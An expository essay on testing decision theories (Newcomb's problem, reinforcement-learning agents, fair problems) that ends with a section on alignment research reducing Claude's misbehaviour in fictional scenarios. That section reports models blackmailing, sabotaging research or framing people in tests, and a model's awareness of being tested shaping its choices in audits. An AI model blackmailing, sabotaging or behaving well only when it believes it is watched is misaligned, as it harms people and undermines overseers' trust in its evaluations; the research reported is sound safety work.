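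An experimenter testing theories on Newcomb's problem has to choose what to vary. The experimenter can vary the act and hold fixed everything it does not cause, including the forecast, in which case taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. Or the experimenter can vary the theory people follow, starting before the predictor examines them, in which case followers of a one-boxing theory usually get the $1 million. The experiment does not settle the old dispute, because the two sides can agree on every result and still disagree about whether rationality belongs to acts or to theories.

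Greene argues that people who care about success should test theories. If people have the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck, it would be odd if some did worse because they were rational. The smoking lesion is easy to handle on this approach, because neither the decision to smoke nor the theory behind it affects who has the lesion.

He applies both puzzles to a theory that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. Under this theory, people should follow the plan they would have bound themselves to, judged by the beliefs they had before any evidence. Meacham left open whether to judge plans causally or evidentially. If plans are judged evidentially, the best one is to abstain from smoking, which fails the second test. If they are judged causally, the best plan is to smoke, which passes that test, but a plan to take one box helps only if the predictor has not yet made the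 forecast. If the forecast takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, for example, a person with no evidence would have to estimate the chance that they are living before that moment, and it is unclear how they could.

Bell and colleagues analysed agents that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Such an agent keeps an estimate of what each act pays, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. The average payoffs are

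one box: 10p

two boxes: 5 + 10p

An agent that always takes one box gets 10. But whenever it tries taking both, the box is almost certainly full, and it gets about 15. It therefore comes to prefer two boxes, p falls, and the box is usually empty. The agent then gets 5 each time, and trying one box again would bring it almost nothing.

The main theorem generalizes this. Suppose that an agent's estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, and that it eventually almost always takes the acts with the highest estimates. If its policy settles at all, it must settle on a ratifiable one, where no act would pay more given that policy. How good that is depends on the environment:

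| Environment | Where the agent can settle | Average payoff | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | 5 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | each city half the time | 5 | 5 |
| The same, but dying in Aleppo pays 5 | Aleppo two-thirds of the time | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Choosing A or B with a player who follows the same policy | always A, always B, or A a third of the time | 2, 1 or 0.7 | 2 |

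The theorem does not guarantee that an agent will settle. In Death in Damascus, an agent that always favours one act can't give both acts equal probability, so it keeps changing its mind.

Small changes in the set-up can also change what an agent learns. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, instead of the act's probability, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and a standard agent can learn to take one box. Other researchers have studied agents that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts, and these agents usually learn the policy that EDT recommends.

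An unusual environment can reverse almost any ranking. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes one that simulates the agent at each step to find out what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets +1 if it would have acted the same way and −1 otherwise. An agent that ignores rewards, and so never learns from them, gets a perfect score.

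Greene excludes problems that reward or punish people for the theory they hold. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem, this rule allows Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon pays people who would take both boxes in the original problem, because the demon looks at what people would do and not at their theory. Suppose that the predictors never err, and that a share w of problems are Newcomb's and the rest are the Revenge. Average winnings are then

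habitual one-boxers: 1,000 + 999,000w

habitual two-boxers: 1,001,000 − 1,000,000w

One-boxers do better only if slightly more than half the problems are Newcomb's. Greene himself suspects that no theory is best in every suitable environment. Ranking the theories therefore requires knowing how common each problem is, and there is no obvious way to find that out for problems about perfect predictors.

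Engineers are in a better position, because they can observe the environment their machines will meet, but that environment may change in response to the machines. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Careful driving might do much better in the trial. But once many careful self-driving cars are on the road and people know how they drive, other drivers may cut them off more often, so the trial would have overstated how well careful driving works.

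### Training an AI model on the test

Developers of language models can also write as many new cases as they like and count how often a model misbehaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios that tempt an AI to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They mainly used two older Claude models whose initial training predated the publication of these scenarios, so neither could have been trained on accounts of them.

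They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resists the temptation. For a second set, they had a model write responses under instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the AI was refusing. A third set was quite different. In it a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These are the results, with the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

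| Training text | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers then ran a separate automated audit that looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour in this audit, which looks like overfitting. The model trained on advice did best.

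Most of the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning in the advice rather than its format. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by leaving out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

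The researchers tried many versions of their training text and could see how each one scored on the test. If they used those scores to choose between versions, the test was no longer fully held out, which makes the separate audit more important. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour was evidently tied to that character.

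*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports similar transfer for a method of deciding. The researchers asked models for probabilities, then changed only the utilities and the wording of the problem. They trained models to combine probabilities and utilities consistently, and across 20 datasets this training often carried over to subjects and wordings it had not included.

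These successes may not be typical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Audits are also becoming harder to interpret. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic judged that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said little about what the model would have chosen otherwise, so a good result could partly reflect how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.
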